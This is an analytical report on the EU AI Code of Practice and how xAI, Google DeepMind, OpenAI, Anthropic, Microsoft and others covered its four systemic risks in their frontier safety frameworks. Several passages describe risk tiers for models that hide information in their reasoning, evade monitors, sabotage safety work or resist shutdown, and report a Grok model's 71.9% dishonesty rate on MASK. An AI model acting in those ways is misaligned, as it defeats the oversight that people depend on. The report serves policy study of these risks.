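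Each company chooses how much risk to accept. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the tiers as a check on this freedom, because a company that has defined them in advance can't freely change its tolerance before a release. This seems a little too optimistic, because a signatory can update its framework and so could raise a tier shortly before a release. However, it would have to record and explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office, which would make raising the tier awkward.

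The company documents all of this in the model report. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risk and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. These details should let a regulator see whether the company studied manipulation seriously or only reported a single benchmark score.

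After the release, the company must monitor how people use the chatbot and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exception applies. This seems especially important for manipulation, since a real influence campaign may work very differently from a laboratory conversation. The company can't take legal action against these evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

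### Whether other criteria can replace risk tiers

Measure 4.1 of the Code lets a signatory use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" where capability tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks other than the four specified ones. Signatories therefore can't use this option for manipulation, though some might argue that tiers don't suit it because its effects depend so much on who uses a model and on whom.

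A signatory therefore can't satisfy the chapter by writing that it handles manipulation through its usage policy and monitoring. Those are safeguards, and the company would still need a measurable tier to determine when they are required and when they are no longer enough.

The second draft required tiers for every risk a company identified, but let the company define them by harmful scenarios or expected harm instead of capabilities. The final text is stricter than that draft about the four listed risks, but looser about other risks.

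The rule also affects loss of control. Tiers can take a model's propensities into account, but only in addition to its capabilities. In February 2025 xAI proposed a threshold based on how often a model lies, which is a propensity. On a plain reading of Measure 4.1, xAI would also need to measure a capability, such as how well the model can evade monitoring.

In the chapter's introductory recitals, Samwald and colleagues say that more efficient methods with equal or better safety results deserve recognition. A company could fairly cite this to support new kinds of tests or safeguards, but it is a weak argument for leaving out tiers, because the drafters made an exception for cases where tiers don't work and chose to exclude the four risks from it.

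The meaning of "measurable" is more open to argument, and the chapter's glossary doesn't define it. A tier that reads "significantly more persuasive than a skilled human" might qualify if the company also names a test and a score. Without them, it would be difficult to check whether a model had reached that tier.

Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all signed the safety chapter, so the rule applies to them. Meta didn't sign, so it can argue that other criteria are adequate.

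### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

A signatory must have its framework in place at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the threshold for systemic risk. It must review the framework every year, counting from the model's release, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed. A serious incident with a similar model or a marked change in what the company's own models can do could be enough.

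In the review, the company checks whether the framework suits its models, including those it expects to develop over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the framework, and records any lapses and the reasons for them. If a model turned out to be much more persuasive than its predecessors, for example, the company might have to revise its manipulation tiers before the next annual review.

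Because of these rules, signatories can update their frameworks at different times, so a company that published nothing new in autumn 2025 wasn't necessarily ignoring the Code. But any signatory that released a new systemic-risk model after 2 August 2025 should already have had tiers for all four risks, subject to the leniency the AI Office had promised for the first year.

The AI Office receives much more than the public does. It gets the whole framework and, normally by the time of release, the model report, with nothing blacked out except where national security law requires it. If the Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides an interim version at once. A company generally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

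The public gets summaries at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A signatory may leave out details if publishing them would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework if all its models are about as safe as a reference model, or safer. CSET criticised these limits for significantly reducing outside scrutiny of companies.

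A public framework can therefore be weaker evidence of a company's risk planning than it appears. If it lists manipulation but gives no tier, the company may have sent the tier only to the AI Office, or it may not have one, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Leaving out manipulation altogether is stronger evidence of a gap, since even a short summary would be expected to mention all four compulsory risks. It still doesn't prove that the company has told the AI Office nothing about manipulation.

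### METR's example framework

METR, the non-profit that compared companies' frameworks, has also written an example framework based on the Code. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer. METR updated it on 18 November 2025 and marked which passages come from the Code, which from California's new law on frontier AI and which from elsewhere. METR warned that the text might not fully comply with either set of rules, and said it did not consider the example state of the art or sufficient to make the risks acceptable.

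The imaginary company always assesses the four specified risks and adds others according to their scale, speed and reversibility. It has two tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the lower tier if it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before offering such a model to the public, the company has to check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities. For the higher tier, set at 40 hours, the company promises to give full access only to thoroughly vetted people and to warn government cybersecurity agencies in advance.

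For loss of control, METR wrote separate tiers for AI R&D and sabotage. A model reaches the AI R&D tier if it succeeds half of the time on machine-learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. METR set the hours threshold at eight in August and raised it to 40 in November, which shows how much these numbers depend on judgement. The sabotage tier covers models that could undermine the company's own safety work, for example by giving hidden aims to the models that replace them. Several signs can place a model in this tier, including evidence that it is hiding information in its written reasoning.

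The example's CBRN tier covers only chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than a hundred people. METR left out radiological weapons because it expected them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because AI can't overcome the difficulty of obtaining the material. These are sensible reasons, similar to those OpenAI gave for nuclear risks. But leaving these weapons out means that a framework written with the Code in mind can have a CBRN heading and no tier for radiological or nuclear weapons, much like the framework Meta published in February 2025.

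The section on harmful manipulation does not define a risk tier. METR copied the Code's definition and noted that a developer should define a measurable tier, but left its own entry as "Risk tier: …". It did suggest safeguards, such as never training a model to influence users' opinions surreptitiously, monitoring for large-scale political propaganda, and working with social media platforms that use the model. It named two studies of AI persuasion as possible starting points for evaluations. It gave eleven example scenarios for loss of control, four for cyber offence and two for CBRN, but none for manipulation.

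METR filled in the other three risks in some detail but left the manipulation tier blank in both August and November. This suggests that no widely accepted threshold for manipulation was available to copy, although METR may have left the tier blank only because it specialises in testing how autonomous models are. A company that used the example as a template would have to set its own threshold. If it kept only the definition and the safeguards, its manipulation section would fall short of Measure 4.1.

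## Who signed the Code and who refused

Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI therefore committed to assessing the same four risks.

### July and August 2025

The European Commission set no deadline for signing the Code, but it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August, which gave them about three weeks to decide. The Commission wanted the AI Office to know who planned to follow the Code before the AI Act's duties began on 2 August.

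If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have written common rules itself through an implementing act, a legal instrument for applying an EU law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* page. Even companies that disliked the Code therefore had some reason to prefer it to rules written by the Commission.

*The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) reports that several industries called for a pause in applying the Act. The Commission replied in July that the legal deadlines would stand, but it was willing to discuss when companies would have to implement the Code and suggested the end of 2025.

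The day after publication, Meta, Google and OpenAI were still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Google, had already called the Code's demands disproportionate.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign. The same day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign. OpenAI had already said it would sign, and Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Google agreed on 30 July but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign part of the Code.

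On 1 August the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission also published the first list of signatories. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that it had 26 names, including Microsoft and Amazon. By 4 August the Commission had added a note below the list about xAI's partial signature.

### Changes to the list

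The list grew to 28 names by the spring of 2026, but in September 2026 the European Commission listed only 21 full signatories. Eight of the original names were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA were new. The Commission gave no reason for the departures on its page.

Microsoft and Amazon were still full signatories, xAI was still listed separately, and Meta was still absent. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so Microsoft, Amazon and xAI could have left before enforcement began in August 2026. Their decision to stay suggests they found the commitments tolerable, though leaving then would also have drawn attention.

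Many of the 21 signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers, so their number is a poor measure of how widely companies have accepted the four risks. Meta's absence matters more than the departure of eight small organisations because Meta builds some of the largest models.

### The companies' reasons

Microsoft explained its position publicly before it had decided whether to sign. Smith said the company still needed to read the documents, but that its goal was "to find a way to be supportive", according to Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement. His comments were about working with the regulator and don't show what Microsoft thought of the list of risks.

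Amazon does not appear to have explained publicly why it signed. It did so despite criticism from CCIA Europe, but the trade association represents many members and may not have reflected Amazon's own view. The legal certainty that the Commission offered is a plausible motive for both companies.

xAI was much more critical. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety chapter, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, a Reuters report. But it called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and said the copyright provisions were clearly an "over-reach".

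One of the copyright chapter's five measures commits signatories to using web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated programs which pages to avoid. xAI did not say which measures it objected to. It did not publicly complain about the four risks, and its February draft had already covered three of them.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, gave the company's reasons for refusing to sign in a LinkedIn post. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* quotes him as writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also mentioned a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the Act. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the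 AI Act* quotes his warning that the Code's over-reach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

Kaplan did not say which measures he thought went too far. He may have meant the copyright rules, the outside evaluators or the reports to the AI Office, and he may have had no objection to the list of risks. Marcelin and Apraxine noted that representatives of large technology companies other than Meta also thought parts of the Code went beyond the Act, while some welcomed the final version as an improvement. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that model providers had won "important concessions" and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

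### Whether the list goes beyond the AI Act

Article 55 refers only to "possible systemic risks", and no other binding article lists the four risks. On a literal reading, then, Kaplan's claim is true of the list.

However, the Act's explanatory introduction does name specific risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the text, which says that "international approaches" have identified several risks that need attention. Three of them are very close to the Code's:

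- CBRN risks, including lower barriers to developing or using weapons.
- Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
- Unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The recital separately mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which the Code treats as possible causes of loss of control.

Manipulation matches the recital less closely. The recital mentions harm to democratic processes and "the facilitation of disinformation", but not manipulation or persuasion. A model could distort people's behaviour through flattery or personal targeting without stating anything false, which would not be disinformation. The recital also doesn't mention deceiving a few high-stakes decision-makers. If Meta wanted to argue that the list exceeds the Act, manipulation would be its best example.

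A recital can guide the interpretation of a law but can't create a duty by itself. Recital 110 is still strong evidence of what lawmakers meant by "systemic risk", so a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that, for example, cyberattacks were not even a possible systemic risk under Article 55.

Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, cites this recital as a basis for the four risks. It also cites Article 56(1), which tells the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice. Article 56(2) offers further support, because it says codes should cover "the type and nature of the systemic risks". Lawmakers evidently expected a code to say more about the risks than Article 55 does.

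The drafters also left the recital's bias and privacy risks off the compulsory list.

The European Commission answers the charge of over-reach by saying that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet duties they already have. This is correct in the sense that nobody has to sign. But a company that signs takes on more than the Act demands in at least one way, because it gives up the chance to argue under Article 55 that one of the four risks doesn't arise from its model.

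The Commission's approval of the Code also doesn't settle whether the Code goes beyond the Act. Under Article 56(6), the Commission assesses whether a code *covers* the Act's obligations, so a code could pass and still contain more than the Act requires.

Meta's claim has some merit as a description of the Code's procedures, but it is a weak reason to leave the risks themselves out of a framework. The Act very probably requires developers of frontier models to consider CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, and it gives them good reason to consider at least some forms of manipulation.

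### What each choice means in law

The European Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code, so signatories such as Microsoft and Amazon can expect the AI Office to compare their work with a known text. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories have since formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. They could use it to discuss what unclear terms mean, such as "measurable" risk tiers.

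Signing also has a drawback for developers, because it makes gaps in their frameworks easier to identify. If Amazon's framework had no tier for manipulation, the AI Office could point to the exact measure Amazon had promised to follow. To make the same complaint about Meta, which did not sign, the AI Office would first have to establish what Article 55 requires.

xAI has the same commitments on systemic risk as Microsoft and Amazon, and its complaints about the rest of the Code don't weaken them. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits only for the duties that chapter covers. xAI must therefore show by other means that it complies with Article 53. Besides the copyright policy and the summary of training data, the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists two duties to share information. xAI must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model,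 and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits.

xAI has escaped the Code's particular methods for meeting these duties but not the duties themselves. Its copyright policy, for example, must still use state-of-the-art technology to detect when rightsholders have opted out of the use of their work.

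Meta has to show by means other than the Code that it meets Articles 53 and 55. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", in which a company compares its own measures with those in the Code. Meta can argue that a different method works equally well, but it may still have to explain why it has no tier for manipulation. This partly supports Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty.

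The Commission also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Releasing a model openly, as Meta has done with Llama, wouldn't remove these duties. The Act exempts some open-source models from the documentation rules, but not models with systemic risk.

Meta can still sign the Code, and a signatory that withdrew would face the same legal duties as Meta does now. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so each company would have to decide again if the list of risks changed. The Commission could also use an implementing act to give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU, although member states' experts could block this by a qualified majority. In September 2026 the Commission still described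 the Code as voluntary.

### What to expect from the companies' later frameworks

If the Code affects which risks companies cover, the signatories' frameworks should have changed in specific ways after those companies released new models covered by the safety chapter.

| Company | Chapters signed | Gaps in February 2025 | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All three | Manipulation; part of loss of control | Measurable tiers for both |
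| Amazon | All three | Manipulation; part of loss of control | Measurable tiers for both |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Manipulation; loss of control only in draft | A manipulation tier and finished, capability-based tiers for loss of control |
| Meta | None | Manipulation; loss of control; radiological and nuclear risks | No promised additions, but some pressure from the Act to cover or explain the gaps |

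If Microsoft, Amazon and xAI filled these gaps and Meta didn't, that would suggest that signing mattered, but it wouldn't prove it, because the companies chose whether to sign. Signing required less change from a company that already planned to test for manipulation, and Meta may have refused partly because its own method made slow or accidental harms hard to include.

If Meta, which refused to sign, added the same risks to its safety framework as the signatories did, signing could not fully explain why companies added them. The AI Act, American state laws, or more capable models that made the dangers harder to ignore might have led to the changes. The Code could still have contributed, since the Commission encourages companies that refuse to sign to compare themselves with it.

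The clearest evidence that the list has little influence would be a signatory releasing a new frontier model and telling the AI Office that it had no risk tier for manipulation. Outsiders are unlikely to see that exchange, so the best public evidence would be a signatory's framework that omits manipulation entirely. A framework that adds only a heading and a definition for manipulation would be weak evidence that the list has influence.

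## The first frameworks published after signing

xAI published a new safety framework on 20 August 2025, three weeks after it announced that it would sign the safety chapter. The framework still had no domain for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added one in September, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept manipulation out of their main frameworks and covered it in separate documents written for regulators.

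### xAI's framework of August 2025

xAI (2025) called the new document its Risk Management Framework. It came three months later than xAI had promised in February and kept the draft's two domains, malicious use and loss of control. The draft had applied only to future models, but this version also covered the Grok models that people were already using.

The "X%" placeholders were gone. xAI now had two numerical criteria for releasing a model:

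- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- The model must be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, which compares its answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

Neither limit is a risk tier in the Code's sense, because the Code requires tiers to describe capabilities. The limit on restricted questions measures how well xAI's safeguards work, and the limit on dishonesty measures a propensity. A model could become much better at designing pathogens without getting closer to either limit, as long as it kept refusing to help. xAI therefore had not stated how capable a model could become before it needed stronger protection, for example against theft.

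xAI did list tests of dangerous capabilities. They included questions on practical laboratory work with viruses, laboratory protocols in which the model has to find a planted mistake, and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. But it set no limits on the scores. The February draft had at least suggested some, such as 15% on the virology test and 30% on Cybench. The best models of the time already scored about 35% on both, so xAI would have had to make Grok refuse or fail many of the questions to stay within those limits. That may be why it dropped them.

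The most developed part of xAI's framework concerned biological and chemical weapons. xAI and outside experts had identified five steps at which an attacker might need help: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the theory and carrying out the laboratory methods. Automated filters scanned conversations for these topics and blocked the answers.

xAI did much less about the other misuse risks. It concluded that its models did not substantially raise the risk of nuclear or radiological attacks, partly because governments control the materials so strictly. For cyberattacks, it relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional.

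xAI's framework uses the word "manipulation" twice, once about people trying to trick the model and once about the genes of pathogens. Its section on loss of control comes closest to covering the Code's manipulation risk, naming deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery) as worrying tendencies. xAI planned to test for both and instructed its models not to mislead users. These measures would catch some manipulation, but a model that wrote thousands of misleading political messages at a user's request could pass both tests, because it would not be lying to that user or flattering them.

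xAI's August framework included fewer measures for loss of control than its February draft. The draft had suggested limits for four measures of a model's values, including how much it valued coercive power and whether it would accept changes to its values. xAI dropped all four, which were the measures closest to the Code's concerns about power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. It also softened some promises. In February xAI said it would "immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat of serious harm, but in August it said it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted.

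xAI soon released a model that failed one of its two criteria. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Grok Code Fast 1 came out a week after the framework with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK. xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant, because it was meant for coding. The framework did allow for releases whose benefits outweighed the risks shown by a benchmark, so xAI could claim to have followed it. But a threshold with such a broad exception does little to constrain the company, and a model that writes and runs code by itself seems a poor candidate for an exemption from a loss-of-control test.

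### xAI's later versions

xAI (2025) renamed the document its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework in a version dated 30 December. It stated that the framework complied with California's new law on frontier AI and quoted that law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. It doesn't cover manipulation, and xAI didn't add it. xAI had by then been committed to the Code's four risks for about five months, but it had revised its framework mainly for California.

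All four risks appeared in the version that took effect on 30 June 2026.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Malicious use; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control | CBRN; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Limits on capability scores | Examples for six benchmarks | None | None | None |
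| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | No limit | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No limit |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Example: under 50% | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No limit |
| Limits on power-seeking and related values | Examples for four measures | None | None | None |

xAI (2026) credited the Code's safety chapter in two footnotes, one on its terminology and one on its choice of the four domains. It also adopted much of the chapter's procedure. xAI now promises to gather evidence from outside the model, run state-of-the-art tests, model each risk, estimate its probability and severity, and keep monitoring after release. This is unusually direct evidence of the Code's influence, because the company itself names the Code as its source.

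xAI explains how it addresses CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control under separate headings, but it has no section on manipulation, which it only lists and defines. The definition refers to models with "high manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm. This is Google DeepMind's wording from the previous September, and xAI seems to have taken it from there. The definition omits the Code's references to distorting beliefs and deceiving high-stakes decision-makers.

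xAI's list of risks therefore grew while its published thresholds disappeared. The company writes that it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" before accepting a risk, but it describes none of them. It may have given them to the AI Office, which the Code allows. Members of the public, however, could check Grok Code Fast 1 against a number in August 2025 and had no number to check a new model against in July 2026.

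### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework on 22 September 2025, less than eight weeks after Google agreed to sign the Code. The framework centres on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The new version added a level for harmful manipulation.

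According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model and be reasonably likely to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

Google DeepMind called the level "exploratory" and warned that it might change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk was at an early stage. Even so, before releasing a model that reaches the level, the company must add safeguards and review a safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced the risk enough. The framework's levels for misalignment, also exploratory at the time, had no such requirements.

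Google DeepMind recommended fairly modest protection against theft for a model at the manipulation level. It reasoned that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, so very expensive security was not worth the burden on innovation. Meta and OpenAI used similar reasoning as part of their case for focusing on sudden or irreversible harms, but Google DeepMind kept the risk in its framework and used the reasoning to choose safeguards.

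The definition does not quantify "substantially" or "severe". Google DeepMind uses what it calls early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to each level. It sets alert thresholds for these evaluations but did not publish the thresholds. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of manipulation tests that included studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). So the new domain had some testing behind it from the start, although outsiders could not tell what result would trigger the level.

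The domain covers only misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to manipulate others. The company would have to rely on its misalignment work to catch a model that manipulated people without being asked to.

### Whether the Code prompted Google's change

Google DeepMind's framework does not mention the EU or the Code. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement, does not mention them either. It says the new level builds on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people.

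Some of the wording suggests that the Code influenced the framework anyway. The framework uses the Code's name for the risk, "harmful manipulation". It uses the phrase "systemic risk" once, in a passage on annual reviews, and the conditions it gives there for an earlier review closely follow the Code's. Flynn and colleagues also describe misaligned models that interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, and the Code's definition of loss of control uses the same three verbs.

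The company's explanation doesn't rule out influence from the Code. Google DeepMind could hardly have started a research programme on manipulation and turned it into a capability level in eight weeks, so the signature alone can't explain the change. But manipulation had been on the Code's list since the first draft of November 2024, so Google had plenty of time to anticipate it. Most likely, the research made the addition possible and the Code affected its timing and wording, though the public documents aren't enough to confirm this.

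### The April 2026 revision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, left the definition of the manipulation level unchanged and still called it exploratory. The company raised the recommended security for all its misuse levels, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but not severe. These levels cover CBRN and models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control, but not manipulation.

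This revision developed the framework's treatment of loss of control more than its treatment of manipulation. The company no longer labelled misalignment exploratory, and it added a process for deciding whether that risk was acceptable. It said it might add tracked levels for other risks as its understanding of the threats developed. It also replaced the 2025 framework's only mention of "systemic risk", the EU's term, with "significant and severe risk".

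Work on manipulation continued even though the text did not change. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that randomly assigned people to use no AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model without that instruction, and measured their attitudes before and afterwards. The company linked this research to the exploratory level but did not use the results to set a published threshold in the April revision.

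### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI took longer to respond and did so in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it announced on 28 May 2026, about ten months after signing the Code (OpenAI, 2026). It said the Preparedness Framework, from which it had dropped persuasion in April 2025, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new document was for "specific regulatory obligations", including those under California's law and the Code.

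OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It defines all four of the Code's risks, mostly in the Code's own words, and has three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control.

The CBRN tiers above the lowest closely follow the two thresholds in the Preparedness Framework and, like them, cover only biological and chemical weapons. The top cyber tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. For loss of control, a model reaches the middle tier if it roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people or systems monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers but regards most of them as exploratory.

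OpenAI gives no tier under "Harmful manipulation" and writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research". It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but says it is "still in the early stages" of working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may address such risks better than testing a model beforehand.

OpenAI has a point about influence operations, because a campaign may involve hundreds of accounts and several websites, and a laboratory test of one model will miss most of that activity. Monitoring can also reveal how people really use the model. But it can't replace a capability tier under Measure 4.1, so on a plain reading OpenAI's approach falls short.

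OpenAI says publicly that it is still working out how to assess manipulation risk, which comes close to admitting that it has no tier for it. The document is only a summary, so OpenAI could have given the AI Office a fuller version with a manipulation tier, but that seems unlikely. The apparent lack of a tier suggests that the list has had little influence on how OpenAI tests its models.

The list had some effect, since OpenAI now acknowledges manipulation as a systemic risk in an official document, a year after removing persuasion from its main framework. So far, though, OpenAI has added only a definition and a preference for monitoring, and it already relied on misuse investigations when it removed persuasion.

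### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic also separates its own policy from its legal compliance. It describes its main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as voluntary. The May 2025 version acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk, but left them out because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026 and updated it again in April.

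Anthropic (2026) listed the policy's current thresholds on a transparency page updated on 23 July. They covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in key areas such as AI. Neither manipulation nor cyber offence had a threshold, although Anthropic said it also studied cybersecurity and election integrity.

Anthropic's compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers more risks. When Anthropic announced it in December 2025, the company said it covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. The July 2026 page lists the same risks and adds harmful manipulation. Anthropic probably added that risk to the framework between the two dates, though the first announcement may have left it out.

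Regulation is the most plausible reason for the difference between Anthropic's two frameworks. If the company had decided for its own reasons that manipulation was ready for a formal threshold, it would naturally have put one in its voluntary policy. The California law that prompted the compliance framework can't fully explain the addition, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention manipulation. The EU's Code does name manipulation as a risk, and Anthropic has said that it uses public documents, including the compliance framework, to meet requirements in the Code, California and New York.

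OpenAI announced its document about two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and xAI's fourth version took effect about one month before. If Anthropic added manipulation after December, it also did so in the months before enforcement began. The timing fits a response to enforcement better than a response to signing, since all three companies had committed to the list the previous summer.

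A separate compliance document makes it harder to say whether a company "covers" manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover it in the documents they wrote for regulators, but neither lists it as a tracked risk in the framework it presents as its own best judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, argued that the separation was unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single framework. The AI Office can hold a company to the risks in its compliance document, but including a risk there is weaker evidence that the company has changed its mind about which dangers matter.

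### Outside comparisons in late 2025

Three organisations compared companies' frameworks at the end of 2025, before most of these compliance documents existed. Their comparisons therefore show how little had changed in the first months after signing.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' frameworks with the Code's measures on identifying and modelling risks. It looked at eight companies in November and found public frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The institute described each framework but gave no scores. Its table didn't include Microsoft or Amazon.

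Of the five frameworks, only Google DeepMind's included harmful manipulation as a domain. The institute noted that the company attributed its choice of domains to "early research" without describing a formal method. It found that xAI's framework did not describe a formal process for identifying risks either. xAI had worked out the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, but had not combined them into the specific attack scenarios that the Code also requires.

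Companies were also vague about how they would find risks that weren't already on their lists. Google DeepMind promised to keep looking for new domains, and the institute pointed to general practices at OpenAI and Anthropic, such as adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Meta, the only one of the five that had refused to sign the Code, had the clearest procedure. It promised to design new tests for any new outcome that its expert workshops identified.

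METR's December comparison of twelve frameworks was also descriptive. Together with the March edition, it suggests that coverage of manipulation grew little overall among the largest developers, since Google DeepMind had added the risk and OpenAI had removed it. METR's finding that Anthropic had no domain called loss of control holds only if the compliance framework Anthropic published that month is excluded, because that framework had one.

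Only the third comparison gave scores. Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, divided their 65 criteria into four groups. One group, risk identification, covered how a company classifies known risks, whether it searches for unknown ones and how it models the path from a risk to harm. The median score for this group was 16%, slightly below the overall median of 18%.

The criteria come partly from industries with decades of experience in managing risk, so low scores are not surprising. Comparing the AI companies with each other is more useful. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 47% on risk identification, about three times the median. Most companies could therefore have improved a great deal by copying their competitors.

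Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks tended to focus on predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence. Adding the Code's four risks would do little to fix this, because the categories would still be predefined. The Code's requirement to search for other systemic risks addresses the problem more directly, but meeting it takes much more work than adding a heading to a framework.

The study scored whether a company had written down a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. By that method, xAI's June 2026 framework would probably score higher on risk identification than its August 2025 one, even if xAI had run no additional tests, because the newer framework commits the company to a taxonomy of risks and scenarios for each systemic risk.

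## Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks in 2026

Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework in February 2026 but set no threshold for either. Amazon, which also signed the Code of Practice, has not publicly added either risk, although it has published more tests of dangerous capabilities than Microsoft has.

### Microsoft's revision of February 2026

Microsoft now tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation in addition to the three capabilities from 2025 (CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy). Its definition of loss of control closely follows the Code's. It defines harmful manipulation as the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". This definition is also close to the Code's, but it leaves out the deception of a few high-stakes decision-makers.

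In a change log at the end of the document, Microsoft calls the new version a "One year update following finalization of the EU Code of Practice" and also cites two state laws, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It doesn't say which of these texts prompted each change. The California act doesn't cover manipulation, so it can't be the reason Microsoft added that risk.

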